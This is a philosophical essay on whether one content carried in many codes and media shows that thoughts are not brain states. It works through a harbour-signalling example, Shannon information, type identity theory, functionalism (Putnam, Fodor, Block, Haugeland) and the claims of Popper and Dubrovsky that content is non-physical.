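# One content in many languages, codes and media, and what it shows about mind and brain

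## The argument from one message in many forms, and the terms it uses

The same message can be spoken or written, put into different codes, or translated into different languages. Philosophers of mind have compared this with the relation between a thought and the brain, since two people, or one person on two occasions, may think the same thing while their neurons behave differently. They have drawn conflicting conclusions from the comparison about the mind-body problem, the question of how mental states relate to physical ones. Some conclude that the mind is something like a program, which different machines can run. Others conclude that the content of a thought is not physical, and still others that the comparison has no bearing on whether mind and brain are identical.

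In 2017 a contributor to The Philosophy Forum who writes as Wayfarer gave a compact version of the argument. In the example, a lookout in a watchtower at a harbour entrance sees a ship on the horizon and hoists three flags, which show the number of masts, the ship's nationality and whether it is expected before or after noon. A steam-horn alerts a shipping clerk in an office about a mile away. The clerk reads the flags through a telescope, writes down that a three-masted Greek ship is arriving this afternoon, and sends this in Morse code to the harbourmaster's cottage, where a second clerk enters it in a log-book. Wayfarer asked, "what stays the same, and what changes?"

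The message's medium changes from coloured cloth to ink, then to sound, and then back to ink. The word "information" has more than one sense, and in its best-defined sense the information does not stay the same, although Wayfarer gave the natural answer that it does.

### Why the amount of information is not the content

That sense comes from Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a message as one selected from a set of possible messages. If all the messages are equally likely, the amount of information is the logarithm of their number. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives.

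Wayfarer gives no numbers, so suppose that the lookout's flags distinguish 4 classes of mast, 16 nationalities and 2 arrival times. The lookout can then send

4 × 16 × 2 = 128 different reports, and log₂ 128 = 7 bits.

The mast flag contributes 2 of these bits, the nationality flag 4 and the arrival flag 1. Seven on-off switches could store any report the lookout can make.

Suppose instead that a white or black knight stands on one of the 64 squares of a chessboard, and someone reports its colour and square. There are 2 × 64 = 128 possible reports, so each choice among them is again 7 bits. The reports about the knight and the ship have the same quantity of information but differ in content. The two parties could even use the same flags for both, with a different book of meanings. Shannon and Weaver (1949), in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, give a more extreme case, in which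 the sender can choose only between the whole text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". Either choice is one bit. They add that, strictly, the measure applies to the situation of choice and not to the individual message.

The quantity of information can also change while the content stays the same. Suppose the first clerk sends GREEK THREE MASTER ARRIVES AFTER NOON. As one of the lookout's 128 reports, this carries 7 bits. As a string of 37 characters from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, each equally likely, it carries 37 × log₂ 27, or about 176 bits. Unequal probabilities also change the figure. The general formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information* sets beside several rival measures, is the negative logarithm of the message's probability. In a port where every second report is of a three-masted Greek ship due after noon, that report therefore carries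 1 bit. A lookout who mistakes a Turkish ship for a Greek one sends as many bits as one who gets it right, provided the probabilities are the same.

None of this is a defect in the theory, since Shannon stated at the outset that meaning was irrelevant to the engineering problem. But it does mean that whatever is preserved from watchtower to log-book, and makes the log entry true or false, is not a number of bits.

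### Content, carrier and code

What a sentence, signal or thought says or is about is usually called its content. Here the content is that a three-masted Greek ship arrives this afternoon. Many philosophers would call this a proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005), they use that term for the meanings of sentences, the things people believe or doubt, and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. This range of uses partly explains why the harbour example is tempting as a model of the mind. If the harbourmaster reads the log and comes to believe exactly what the entry means, then messages and thoughts share their contents, and one might expect them to be alike in other ways.

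A carrier is the physical thing or process that bears a content, such as ink, sound, flags or neural activity. A code is a rule that pairs carriers with messages. It can work on small units, as Morse does with letters, or on large ones, as in the greeting telegrams of Shannon's day, which reduced a sentence or two to a short sequence of numbers.

Counting carriers requires a distinction between types, which are kinds, and tokens, which are their particular instances. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the distinction in a passage that Liebesman quotes at length in *Types and Tokens*. Peirce observes that a printed page has about twenty occurrences of "the", yet English has only one word "the", so the occurrences are tokens of a single type. Yesterday's hoist for a three-masted Greek ship and today's identical hoist are likewise two tokens of one type, whereas a hoist and a burst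 of Morse belong to different types. Only the difference between types matters to the argument below, because two hoists can be told apart without a change of code. One type of carrier can also have several contents, since the words "arriving this afternoon" in Monday's log and in Tuesday's are about different afternoons.

The step from the first clerk's note to Morse is an exact recoding, a change of code from which the original string of symbols can be fully recovered. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2004) recommends a table for radio services that pairs each letter with one signal, such as dot-dash for *a* and dash-dot-dot-dot for *b*. A receiver can use the table in reverse to recover every letter, though not whether it was a capital, as long as the sender keeps the gaps right. For example, two dots close together are an *i*, but two dots with a longer pause between them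 are a pair of *e*'s. A clerk who knew no English could recode an English message or gibberish equally well.

Translation changes the language and is meant to keep the meaning, but no rule guarantees that it will. Wayfarer's log-book is not said to be in another language, and other languages come up only later, as further ways to encode the same information. But suppose the second clerk writes in Italian. The linguist Roman Jakobson described translation as involving "two equivalent messages in two different codes", which makes it sound like what the Morse operator does. His own example shows the difference. The usual Russian counterpart of "cheese" does not cover cottage cheese, so a Russian speaker who wants both has to ask for both. A machine can check whether a string of letters has come back intact, but whether an Italian sentence means the same as an English one is a matter of judgement,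 and competent judges may disagree.

Real signal books fall between the two. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *International Code of Signals* (2020) is the United States edition of a code that an international committee prepared in nine languages, Greek among them, mainly for safety at sea when crews lack a common language. Each signal has a complete meaning. Crews can send CP, for instance, by flag, flashing light, sound or radio to tell another ship that help is on its way. A Greek officer and a Japanese officer can each look up CP and act on it. They don't have to translate it, because the committee has already translated a fixed list of messages. Crews have to spell out the names of ships and places, which are not on the list.

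Even in the harbour chain, the messages differ slightly in meaning. The third flag means "after noon", but the clerk writes "this afternoon". If the ship were due at nine in the evening, the flag would be right and the note wrong. The two count as the same report for most purposes, but they might not for a pilot waiting on the quay. So whether one content has survived depends partly on grain, meaning how finely one describes things and sorts them into kinds. Whether two carriers or two brain states count as the same also depends partly on grain.

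### The equivalence thesis

The argument is against the claim that having a given mental content is the same as being in a given kind of brain state. The name used here for that claim, "equivalence thesis", is not standard. Philosophers usually call it the type identity theory, and Gozzano and Hill, in *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, also call it type physicalism and type materialism.

An identity theorist holds that pain and a certain brain process are one thing, which is a stronger claim than that they are correlated. U. T. Place, whose 1956 paper helped to start the modern debate, compared this claim to the discovery that lightning is an electric discharge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* explains that "lightning" and "electric discharge" differ in meaning, and that it took theory and experiment to show that they refer to the same thing.

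Type identity theory is also stronger than token physicalism, on which each particular mental event is some particular brain event. Suppose the lookout and the harbourmaster both believe that the ship arrives this afternoon. A token physicalist holds that each one's believing is some neural event, and can accept that the two events have no interesting neural property in common. A type identity theorist needs them to share a neural property, because on that theory believing that the ship arrives this afternoon just *is* having that property. Type identity therefore implies token identity, but not the reverse.

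Beliefs are an awkward example for type identity theory. Gozzano and Hill report that most of its advocates apply it only to states with a felt quality, such as pains and tastes, and deny that a property like being a belief about Cleopatra is a neural property. Their reason is roughly that such a belief involves a relation to Cleopatra, who is outside the brain. However, D. M. Armstrong identified beliefs and desires with brain states, and J. J. C. Smart came to agree, while Place resisted. Since the equivalence thesis concerns content in general, it claims more than most type identity theorists do, and an argument could refute the thesis for beliefs without refuting it for pains.

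### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning from the harbour to the brain runs as follows.

1. One content has many kinds of carrier.
2. Identity is one to one: a single thing cannot be identical with each of two different kinds.
3. So a content is not a kind of carrier.
4. Thoughts stand to neural states as contents stand to carriers.
5. So thoughts are not kinds of neural state.

The first half of the argument needs only two kinds of carrier. If the content of the report were identical to both the flag pattern and the Morse pattern, the two patterns would be identical to each other, and they are not. Hill (2019) makes a parallel point about minds in *Mind, identity theory of*. Type physicalism implies a one-one relation between felt states and brain states, but if creatures with very different brains had the same felt states, the relation would be one-many.

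For flags and Morse, Step 1 is nearly a plain observation, but it still depends on how one sorts carriers into kinds. Cloth and sound differ in almost every physical respect, yet a flag hoist and a Morse transmission may share an abstract structure, and someone might count that structure as a kind. For brains, the question is partly empirical. No identity theorist expects two brains to match neuron for neuron, so the question is whether the activity that goes with one content is alike at some coarser level, and what brain recordings show about that.

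Step 2 is a point of logic and hard to dispute, but an identity theorist can still choose what goes on each side of the identity sign. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* describes two strategies. One restricts the identity to a particular species or structure, which is like saying that the content is one pattern in flags and another in Morse. The other allows disjunctive kinds, so that the content is a single kind whose members are flag hoists of one pattern or Morse transmissions of another. Both keep identity one to one, but the second is open to doubt because such a disjunction may be only a list and not a kind.

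According to step 3, a content is not any one kind of carrier. Wayfarer went on to conclude that it is not physical, but this needs a further premise, because something can be physical without being any one kind of carrier.

Step 4 is the weakest step, and it can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, it means only that one thought can occur with many kinds of neural state. Steps 2 and 4 then yield the conclusion without the harbour example, and the argument is close to the one Hilary Putnam built in the 1960s from the variety of creatures that can feel pain. On the broad reading, thoughts are related to brains as messages are to flags and ink, so the harbour example is evidence about minds. But then the differences between the two cases matter. The log-book carries the content that a Greek ship is arriving without believing it, whereas the harbourmaster does believe it. Flags and ink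 have derived content, which a thing has only because someone interprets it, and nobody interprets the harbourmaster's neurons. An identity theorist can use this difference, because the equivalence thesis is about *having* a content. They can accept everything up to step 3 and agree that the content itself is not a kind of brain state, while still holding that the harbourmaster's belief is one.

Step 4 is even harder to assess for experiences. We understand what it means for a report about a ship to stay the same when the medium changes from flags to Morse, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a toothache to stay the same in a different medium, or how anyone would find out.

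If step 5 does follow, it counts only against type identity. Each particular thought may still be a particular neural event, just as each particular report in the harbour is some cloth, ink or sound. The argument leaves open what all the neural events behind one thought have in common.

### The same argument one level up

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. In a simplified example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce distress, the desire to be rid of it, and wincing or moaning. A state defined by its causal role, regardless of what it is made of, is a functional state. A physical state that plays the role realises the functional state, as a valve or a transistor can realise an amplifier. Multiple realisation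 occurs when physical states of different kinds realise one kind of mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* presents it as a premise of the most influential argument against the identity theory.

So functionalists accept steps 1 to 5 and explain them by the role that the lookout's neurons share with those of a silicon-based creature that has the same thought. But functionalists also make an identity claim. They equate being in pain with being in a certain functional state, just as type identity theorists equate it with being in a certain neural state, and step 2 applies to both claims. Anyone who can find one thought in two creatures whose functional states differ in kind can run the argument again, with "functional state" in place of "neural state".

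The harbour example may already be such a case. The lookout's belief came from seeing a ship, and it led to flags being hoisted. The harbourmaster's belief came from reading a line in a log-book, and it will lead to a berth being cleared. The two believe the same thing, but their beliefs have different causes and effects. A functionalist will reply that only the circumstances differ, and that both beliefs play the same role when described at a suitable level of detail. Either belief would have led to flags being hoisted if the person holding it had been in the watchtower, and to a berth being cleared if that person had been in the cottage. That may well be right, but an identity theorist gives the same reply at step 1 when faced with two brains that differ in detail.

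## The functionalist case from messages and programs to minds

In *How the Mind Works*, the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker (1997) uses a telephone call where Wayfarer uses a harbour. When someone phones their mother in another city, the message starts as vibrating air, becomes electricity in a wire, charges in silicon, flickering light in a fibre-optic cable and electromagnetic waves, and then goes back through these forms until it is air again. Pinker holds that the message stays the same throughout. "In a similar sense", it stays the same when the mother repeats it to the father, although inside her head it takes the form of firing neurons and chemicals diffusing across synapses. Likewise, Pinker adds, the same program could run on valves, modern chips or even a flock of trained pigeons, and its results would come about "for the same reasons" each time.

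Pinker concludes that the mind is "not the brain but what the brain does", specifically its information processing. According to this computational theory of mind, beliefs and desires are information held in symbols, which are physical states of neurons, and thinking consists of symbols causing other symbols. The theory is functionalist, since a neural state counts as a belief about buses because of its causes and effects.

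Pinker's "likewise" treats two comparisons as one: thoughts with messages, which a medium carries, and thinking with running a program, which is something a machine does. If thoughts are like messages, their content doesn't depend on a particular neural format, just as the caller's news doesn't depend on copper wire. An identity theorist can accept that, as with the harbour log-book, because it concerns only the content of a thought and not what it is to have a thought with that content. If thinking is like running a program, much more follows. Anything that runs the right program thinks, whatever it is made of, and no kind of thought is a kind of brain state.

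The mother's part in the example belongs with the comparison to programs, though Pinker presents it as one more change of medium. The telephone network converts one signal into another and back again, and would do the same for a cough or for a language that nobody in the family speaks. The mother passes on what she understood, so she may use quite different words from the caller's. Since the message survives this last stage only because a mind understands it, its survival can't explain what a mind is, and that explanation has to come from the comparison to programs.

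### One machine table in electricity and water

A very small program can show what stays the same when the machine changes. A machine table lists the output and next state for each combination of state and input. In *What is functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block uses the example of a two-state machine that alternates between answering "Odd" and "Even" as it receives 1s. Adding a second input, 0, that leaves the state unchanged makes the machine a parity checker, a device that indicates whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

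The harbour could use one. Suppose it stores each of the lookout's reports on seven on-off switches and adds an eighth, which a clerk sets so that the number of switches that are on is always even. Anyone who later runs the eight settings through a parity checker and gets "odd" knows that at least one switch has slipped. The checker starts in state A and follows this table:

| Present state | Input 0 | Input 1 |
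|---|---|---|
| A | output "even", stay in A | output "odd", go to B |
| B | output "odd", stay in B | output "even", go to A |

For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the outputs are odd, odd, even, odd. The last output is correct because the inputs contain three 1s.

Relays can do this job. A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet, and one kind flips each time a pulse of current arrives, then stays in that position until the next pulse. Water valves can do it too, if each burst of water pushes a piston that gives the valve a quarter-turn, so that it alternates between open and shut.

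| In the table | In the relay machine | In the water machine |
|---|---|---|
| State A | contacts open | valve shut |
| State B | contacts closed | valve open |
| Input 1 | a pulse of current | a burst of water |
| Input 0 | an interval with no pulse | an interval with no burst |
| Output "even" | lamp dark | fountain dry |
| Output "odd" | lamp lit | fountain running |

The two machines differ in material, size, energy and speed, but they have the same number of states, move between them in the same way for each input, and give the same output at each step. This also clarifies Pinker's phrase about the same reasons. The lamp is lit because an odd number of 1s has come in, and one more would put it out. The same explanation applies word for word to the fountain.

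Block's definition of such a state mentions nothing else. Adapted to this table, the definition is that a machine is in state A if there are two properties, P and Q, such that a 1 takes the machine from P to Q with the output "odd" and from Q to P with the output "even", and the machine now has P. In a longer essay, also titled *What Is Functionalism?*, Block (2007) adds that the states of such a machine can have "any natures at all", provided they keep these relations. But the definition mentions inputs and outputs, so someone must first decide that a pulse of current and a burst of water both count as a 1.

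The table also leaves open what its states stand for. A night porter could use the same relay to track whether a lodger is in or out, with one pulse for each trip through the gate, and "odd" would then mean that the lodger is out. One program can therefore carry two messages, just as the flags and the log-book carry one message with no program in common. Searle argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer* that a program by itself cannot be a mind, because programs are purely formal and minds have content. Functionalists have to add something that ties the table's states to particular things in the world. In Pinker's theory this tie is causal. A symbol stands for a thing partly because the thing triggers it through the senses.

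### Putnam's octopus

In 1967 Hilary Putnam proposed that being in pain consists in having this kind of organisation, though with a far more complicated table. His paper, first published as "Psychological Predicates", was reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). It uses probabilistic automata, whose tables give, for each state and each complete set of sensory inputs, the probability of every next state and every motor output. The parity checker is the special case in which all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

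One system can realise several tables at once. Imagine a third machine that counts round a cycle of four states, from 0 to 3 and back to 0, and answers "odd" in states 1 and 3. It realises a four-state table, but anyone who groups 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 will find the parity checker's table in it as well. Putnam therefore speaks of a system's state only relative to a Description, meaning a true statement that the system has states related as in a given table. The hypothesis about pain then has four parts:

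1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. Every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind, which is to say the right functional organisation.
3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind.
4. For each Description of that kind there is a set of sensory inputs such that the organism is in pain exactly when it is receiving some input from the set.

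Putnam concedes that the first part is empty, since everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. The third prevents a swarm of bees from counting as a single organism that feels pain. For the second, he suggests that the organism must have something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience. For the fourth, he suggests that the inputs come from organs that normally signal damage, and that the organism ranks these inputs very low in its preferences. Putnam admits that all this is vague, but he thinks the rival hypothesis is vaguer.

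That rival is the brain-state theory, on which pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. Putnam treats the two theories as competing empirical hypotheses and asks how much must be true for each to be correct. He does not dismiss the brain-state theory as meaningless, or reject it because pain and brain states are different concepts. Two concepts can refer to one thing, as temperature and mean molecular kinetic energy do. The brain-state theory requires a physical-chemical state that the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in, but that is impossible for any physically possible creature that can't feel pain. It must also be a law of nature that any extraterrestrial in pain is in that state.

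Putnam allows that such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and from different kinds of cells, yet have almost the same structure, and evolution might likewise arrive at the same physical correlate of pain everywhere. But the theory covers all psychological states, so if even one psychological predicate, such as "hungry", applies to both a mammal and an octopus but has a different physical-chemical correlate in each, "the brain-state theory has collapsed". Putnam finds it "overwhelmingly probable" that such a predicate exists. A brain-state theorist could still count "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as a single disjunctive state, but Putnam dismisses this as ad hoc.

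Putnam cites no physiology of hunger in either animal, so the probability rests on general knowledge of how much brains differ, and identity theorists have attacked the argument on this point. The functional hypothesis is easier to support because we identify animals' states partly by what the animals tend to do. We call an animal thirsty only if it tends to seek drink and to stop when it has had enough. Any two thirsty animals will therefore at least seem to share a rough organisation, which Putnam acknowledges is an artefact of how we identify such states. This makes his hypothesis safer than the identity theorists', but also less informative at this coarse level of description.

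The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two arguments that readers often merge. If one mental kind has many physical realisations, it follows deductively that the kind is not identical to any one of them. It does not follow that the kind is functional. Functionalism is only a plausible explanation of the variety, and Putnam later gave it up. Multiple realisability does not show that minds are physical either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* points out that Putnam's octopus passage is about physical correlates and never mentions realisation, and Putnam remarks that a body together with a soul, if there are souls, could be a probabilistic automaton.

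### Fodor's extension to the other sciences

Jerry Fodor kept the variety and added the physicalism. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, accepts that every event in any science is a physical event, which is the token physicalism described earlier. He denies that the laws of the special sciences, meaning those other than physics, must therefore reduce to laws of physics. On the standard account of the time, a reduction needed three things:

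- a law of the special science, S₁ → S₂
- bridge laws that pair its terms with physical ones, S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂
- a law of physics, P₁ → P₂

Fodor's example is Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signing a cheque. Each exchange has a true physical description, but a description that covered them all would be an enormous list of alternatives joined by "or". A bridge law would also have to cover every *possible* monetary exchange. Fodor thinks there is no chance that physics has a matching kind, where a kind is a class that figures in laws. The things that have been moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower form a class but not a kind, because no science has a law about them as such.

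On this view, psychology is in the same position as economics. Fodor goes further than Putnam by allowing for variation within a species. Different neurological structures might serve the same psychological function in different people, or in one person at different times. Suitably organised automata might even have the same psychology with no neurology at all. Fodor proposed this as a serious possibility in 1974, when by his account there were firm data only for the broadest matches between psychological and neurological types. How much real brains vary in this way is an empirical question.

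Fodor also gives a reason for rejecting disjunctive kinds, which Putnam had dismissed without argument. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and another that friction causes heat. It is true that either sunlight on plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat, but this does not seem to be a law. Joining laws with "or" does not produce a new law, so the list of all the physical forms of hunger need not be a physical kind, even if someone could write it out. Fodor grants that one can disagree, but then one needs another account of what a natural kind is.

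The same picture explains why the laws of psychology have exceptions. Suppose the relay's contacts rust and stick. The next pulse fails to change the state, so the machine breaks the rule that a 1 takes A to B, while every law of electricity and chemistry still holds. Rust explains the failure, and that explanation applies only to relays. Fodor argues that if economists or psychologists tried to remove all their exceptions by making a separate kind for each physical form, they would lose the generalisations they set out to state. Psychology exists as a science, then, because neurology lacks the kinds that psychology needs, not because neurons are too small to see.

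Millikan (2021) reverses this argument in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*. She argues that if psychological terms name functional properties with many realisations, no single science can deal with everything that has them, and human, ape, Martian and robot psychology are necessarily different sciences. The parity checker gives her some support. An engineer who studies the relay machine for years will learn a lot about rust and sparks, but nothing about the water machine that wasn't already in the table. If minds are like that, a psychology common to people and Martians would contain their shared organisation and its consequences, but very little else learned about one would apply to the other. Fodor would need the shared organisation to be rich, and whether it is depends again on how finely one describes it.

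### Chess and billiards

Some things can't change their material as freely as a parity checker can. In *Two senses of medium independence*, Williams recounts how the philosopher John Haugeland made this point with games in a 1985 book. Two people in penthouses could play chess with thirty-two radio-controlled helicopters on sixty-four rooftops, and it would be real chess. Billiards and football are different, because size, shape and texture affect what happens. A billiard ball's path depends on its weight, its spin and the friction of the cloth, so replacing the balls with helicopters would make a different game or no game at all. Haugeland called this feature of chess "medium independence", a term that has since gained more than one technical sense.

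Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, explains what sets formal games apart. Nothing outside the game makes any difference to it, every piece is definitely on one square or another, and a player can check in a finite number of steps whether a move is legal. As a result, two games can look nothing alike and still be the same. In peg solitaire, the player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg that was jumped. The same game can be played with dominoes and two baskets, and someone could play it that way for a long time without noticing that it was solitaire. Each of the thirty-three holes has a domino labelled with its row and column, and a domino in the first basket stands for a peg in its hole. A jump fills one hole and empties two, so the player moves one domino into the first basket and two into the second.

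Haugeland calls two such systems formally equivalent. Each position in one corresponds to a single position in the other, the starting positions correspond, and whenever a move is possible in one, the corresponding move is possible in the other. Morse code pairs letters with signals just as exactly, but formal equivalence also pairs the moves that can be made from each position. The comparison with programs therefore covers what can happen next, which the comparison with messages leaves out.

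According to Williams, Haugeland thought this might apply to minds too, since brain cells and electronic circuits, though different media, might be media for equivalent systems at some suitable level of abstraction. In that case a computer's mind could be as genuine as helicopter chess. Whether this is possible depends on whether thinking is more like chess or more like billiards, which we can't learn from the games themselves. Haugeland doubts, for instance, that a computer could simulate the physiology of a rat given unusual drugs, except in special cases, because too many subtle interactions might be relevant. Drugs also change moods and thoughts, as Pinker stresses when arguing against an immaterial soul. A functionalist can count a drug's effect as a change in the probabilities in the table. But if the table has to include a great many finely graded effects of this kind, few materials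 other than brain tissue may be able to realise it.

### How a symbol can be a cause

Functionalists also use the comparison to explain how thoughts cause actions. In Pinker's example, Bill caught a bus because he had a desire to see his grandmother and a belief that it went to her house. If either had been different, he would not have got on. Yet this desire has no colour, smell or taste, and it is not obvious how it could move a body. Descartes thought that mind and body were different substances but never explained how one moves the other. Behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle avoided the problem by denying that mental states are causes. According to Block, Ryle took them to be dispositions, so that saying someone is in pain means only saying what they would do in various circumstances. Functionalists treat pain as an internal state that causes the wincing.

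Pinker's answer is that a symbol both carries information and makes things happen. "Information" here means a correlation that a lawful process produces, as when the number of rings in a stump correlates with the age of the tree, and not Shannon's quantity. Pinker imagines a machine that scans a stump and burns one mark on a plank for each ring. It then moves to a smaller stump, from a tree felled at the same time, and sands off one mark for each ring. If the stumps have 50 and 20 rings, 30 marks remain, and the first tree was 30 years old when the second was planted. Each step involves only light, heat and friction, yet the result is a true conclusion from true premises.

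It comes out true because the designer made the physical steps correspond to a subtraction. Haugeland describes the general case, in which the tokens of a formal system lead "two lives", as meaningless counters moved according to rules and as signs that mean something and may be true or false. Logicians have found rules that mention only the shapes of the tokens and yet never lead from truths to a falsehood. A machine that follows such rules can take steps that fit the meanings of the tokens without using those meanings. If Bill's brain works this way, a neural state that carries the information that the bus goes to Grandma's house can interact physically with a state that is his wish to go there, and the two can move his legs in a way that makes sense given both. This doesn't require a soul to move anything, because each state is a physical event with ordinary physical effects.

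Pinker says that the theory "allows meaning to cause and be caused", which is more than the tree-ring machine shows. The machine's scanner responds to light and dark bands. If the bands were painted on, they would carry no information about age, but the machine would burn and sand exactly as before. The theory does explain how a state's effects can fit its meaning, which is a considerable achievement, but it leaves open whether the meaning itself helps cause those effects.

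### What the hardware still affects

Pinker does not think the material is irrelevant, but he argues that the physical properties of brain tissue are not enough for intelligence, because the same kinds of membranes and chemicals occur throughout the animal kingdom, in brain tumours and in cultures in dishes. This reverses Putnam's argument about one program in many materials, since it involves one material with many programs. Pinker's examples are good evidence that the arrangement of neurons matters, but identity theorists can agree, because a kind of brain state may itself be a pattern of activity among neurons.

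He also concedes that circuits made of neurons cannot do exactly what circuits made of silicon do. Silicon is faster, while a neural circuit can match a larger pattern. These differences affect how quickly and easily programs do things, though in Pinker's view they do not determine exactly which things the programs do.

Speed and function are hard to separate in this way. Suppose the relay can follow ten inputs a second and the water valve only one. When inputs come at five a second, the valve misses most of them and its outputs become worthless, so at that rate it does not realise the table. Minds also have to keep up with their surroundings, and a lookout who needed a day to recognise a ship would be useless. A functionalist can write time limits into the table, which seems right for an animal that has to catch prey or avoid being caught. But each limit rules out some materials that could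 otherwise have realised the table.

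## The case that content is not physical, and the replies

Functionalists who reject the identity theory can still hold, as Fodor does, that every particular thought is a physical event. Wayfarer drew a stronger conclusion from the harbour example, which was a challenge to the physicist Rolf Landauer's claim that information is physical. According to Wayfarer, the idea in the lookout's report is not physical, because it is "totally separable" from the physical form in which anyone sends it. As an argument, this runs:

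1. The same content can pass between physical forms that have little or nothing physical in common.
2. So the content is separable from every physical form that it takes.
3. Anything separable from every physical form is not physical.
4. So the content is not physical.

The problem is the word "separable". The report survives if the clerk burns the note once the Morse has gone out, so it does not depend on the note or, by the same reasoning, on any other single carrier. But if someone also burns the log-book and takes down the flags, and everyone forgets the ship, nothing in the example suggests that the report still exists. Similarly, a torch needs a battery, but no particular one. Step 3 is plausible only for something that could exist without any carrier, and the harbour gives no example of that.

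Wayfarer later told frank and armonie, two other forum members, that the argument was "suggestive of a form of dualism", the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different. This did not mean that information is a second kind of substance. In support, Wayfarer cited Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* that "Information is information, not matter or energy", and that no materialism could survive without admitting this.

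Wiener's remark is aimed at an older materialism, which held that the brain secretes thought as the liver secretes bile, though on its own it sounds dualist. It comes at the end of a passage in which he observes that brains and computing machines turn all the power they use into heat, and that the energy spent on each operation is far too small to measure how well they perform. He is telling materialists to distinguish the signals a machine handles from the energy it uses. They can do this and remain materialists, as Pinker does throughout.

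Another forum member offered Wayfarer a second argument, that information is not physical because I still have all of it after giving it to you, whereas giving you a physical thing leaves me with less of it. Srap Tasmaner replied that I keep my copy and give you a new one, and that making the copy takes energy. The premise about physical things is also false, since one candle can light another without losing its flame, and a person can pass on a cold without getting rid of it. Wayfarer then called a full hard drive and an empty one "physically identical" because they weigh the same, but conceded when pressed that the same material is "arranged differently". The arrangement of magnetised regions on a disk is a physical property, just as the disk's weight is.

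### Popper's World 3

The philosopher Karl Popper had already made a fuller case for non-physical content. In *Three Worlds*, Popper (1978) divides reality into World 1 (physical bodies and energy), World 2 (mental states and experiences) and World 3 (products of human minds, such as languages, stories, symphonies and theories). A printed copy of *Hamlet* belongs to World 1, but the play belongs to World 3, because editions of it can differ greatly as physical objects. The contents of theories also belong to World 3, and Popper describes such a content as whatever a translator tries to keep unchanged, even if this is sometimes impossible.

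Popper imagines a physicalist who says that Beethoven's Fifth Symphony does not exist. On this view, only performances, scores, recordings and memory traces in people's brains exist, and people merely talk as if all of these embodied one further thing. Popper objects that some performances are better than others, and that a clumsy one may follow the score exactly while a great one contains a slip. A physicalist would have to explain these differences in quality by how listeners react, and so could not say that a performance was marvellous if few people appreciated it. This argument will persuade only those who already think that artistic merit is objective.

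The argument from logical consequences is stronger. Leonardo often thought that someone could build a machine that flies like a bird, and one might treat the content of that thought as just a feature that his episodes of thinking had in common. Special relativity is harder to treat this way because it has consequences that Einstein did not think of in 1905, and perhaps some that nobody will ever think of, so there is more to the theory than anyone's thoughts about it. Similarly, the whole numbers go on for ever, so nothing physical could embody them all, yet people make discoveries about them, such as Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

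A physicalist can reply that brains and books embody a finite rule, such as "add one", and that the unnoticed consequences are what the rule would yield if someone kept applying it. Popper could then ask what makes statements about steps that nobody will ever take true. This is an old dispute in the philosophy of mathematics, and it doesn't depend on whether messages can change medium.

Popper also argues that World 3 is real because it affects World 1, as when physicists used Einstein's theory in building the atom bomb. He adds that, as far as he knows, these effects always pass through a mind that has grasped the theory. This weakens his case, because his best evidence that a theory is more than people's thoughts is that it has consequences nobody has noticed, and those consequences have had no such effects. For example, E = mc² followed from special relativity before Einstein derived it,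 but nobody could use it to build anything until someone had derived it. A physicalist can therefore attribute the effects to the brains that worked out the equation and the papers that spread it. Popper compares a theory to someone sitting for a portrait, who is passive but still influences the painter. But the sitter does this by reflecting light into the painter's eyes, and Popper describes no comparable process for a number or a theory.

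### Dubrovsky's theory of codes

Popper kept contents in World 3 and experiences in World 2. The Russian philosopher David Dubrovsky, who began work on his theory in the early 1960s, treats experiences themselves as information. His term for conscious states, as the person who has them knows them, is "subjective reality". He holds that they have no mass, energy or spatial properties, whereas brain processes have all of these, and he wants to explain how the two are connected and how a conscious state can move a body. Dubrovsky (2019), in *"The Hard Problem of Consciousness". Theoretical solution of its main questions*, starts from three assumptions:

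1. Information must have a physical carrier and does not exist apart from one.
2. Information is invariant with respect to the physical properties of its carrier. A forecast of rain for tomorrow can come in different languages, in speech, in writing or in Morse, and these carriers may differ in mass, energy, size and duration.
3. A conscious experience, such as seeing an object, can be regarded as information about that object.

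He uses "information" to mean the content of a message, not Shannon's quantity. He regards the first two assumptions as principles that no evidence has refuted, and the third as an intuitively acceptable convention. But much of the disagreement about consciousness is about whether experience is information at all.

Let A be someone's visual image of an object, and X the brain activity that carries it. In Dubrovsky's theory, X is the code in which A exists. The two occur at the same time and have the same cause, but X does not cause A. He calls this relation "code dependence". Evolution or learning establishes it. It is accidental in the sense that something else could have carried the same information. A dog that has learned to expect food at the sound of a bell could have learned to expect it at a flash of light. But once the code is established, the animal's behaviour depends on it.

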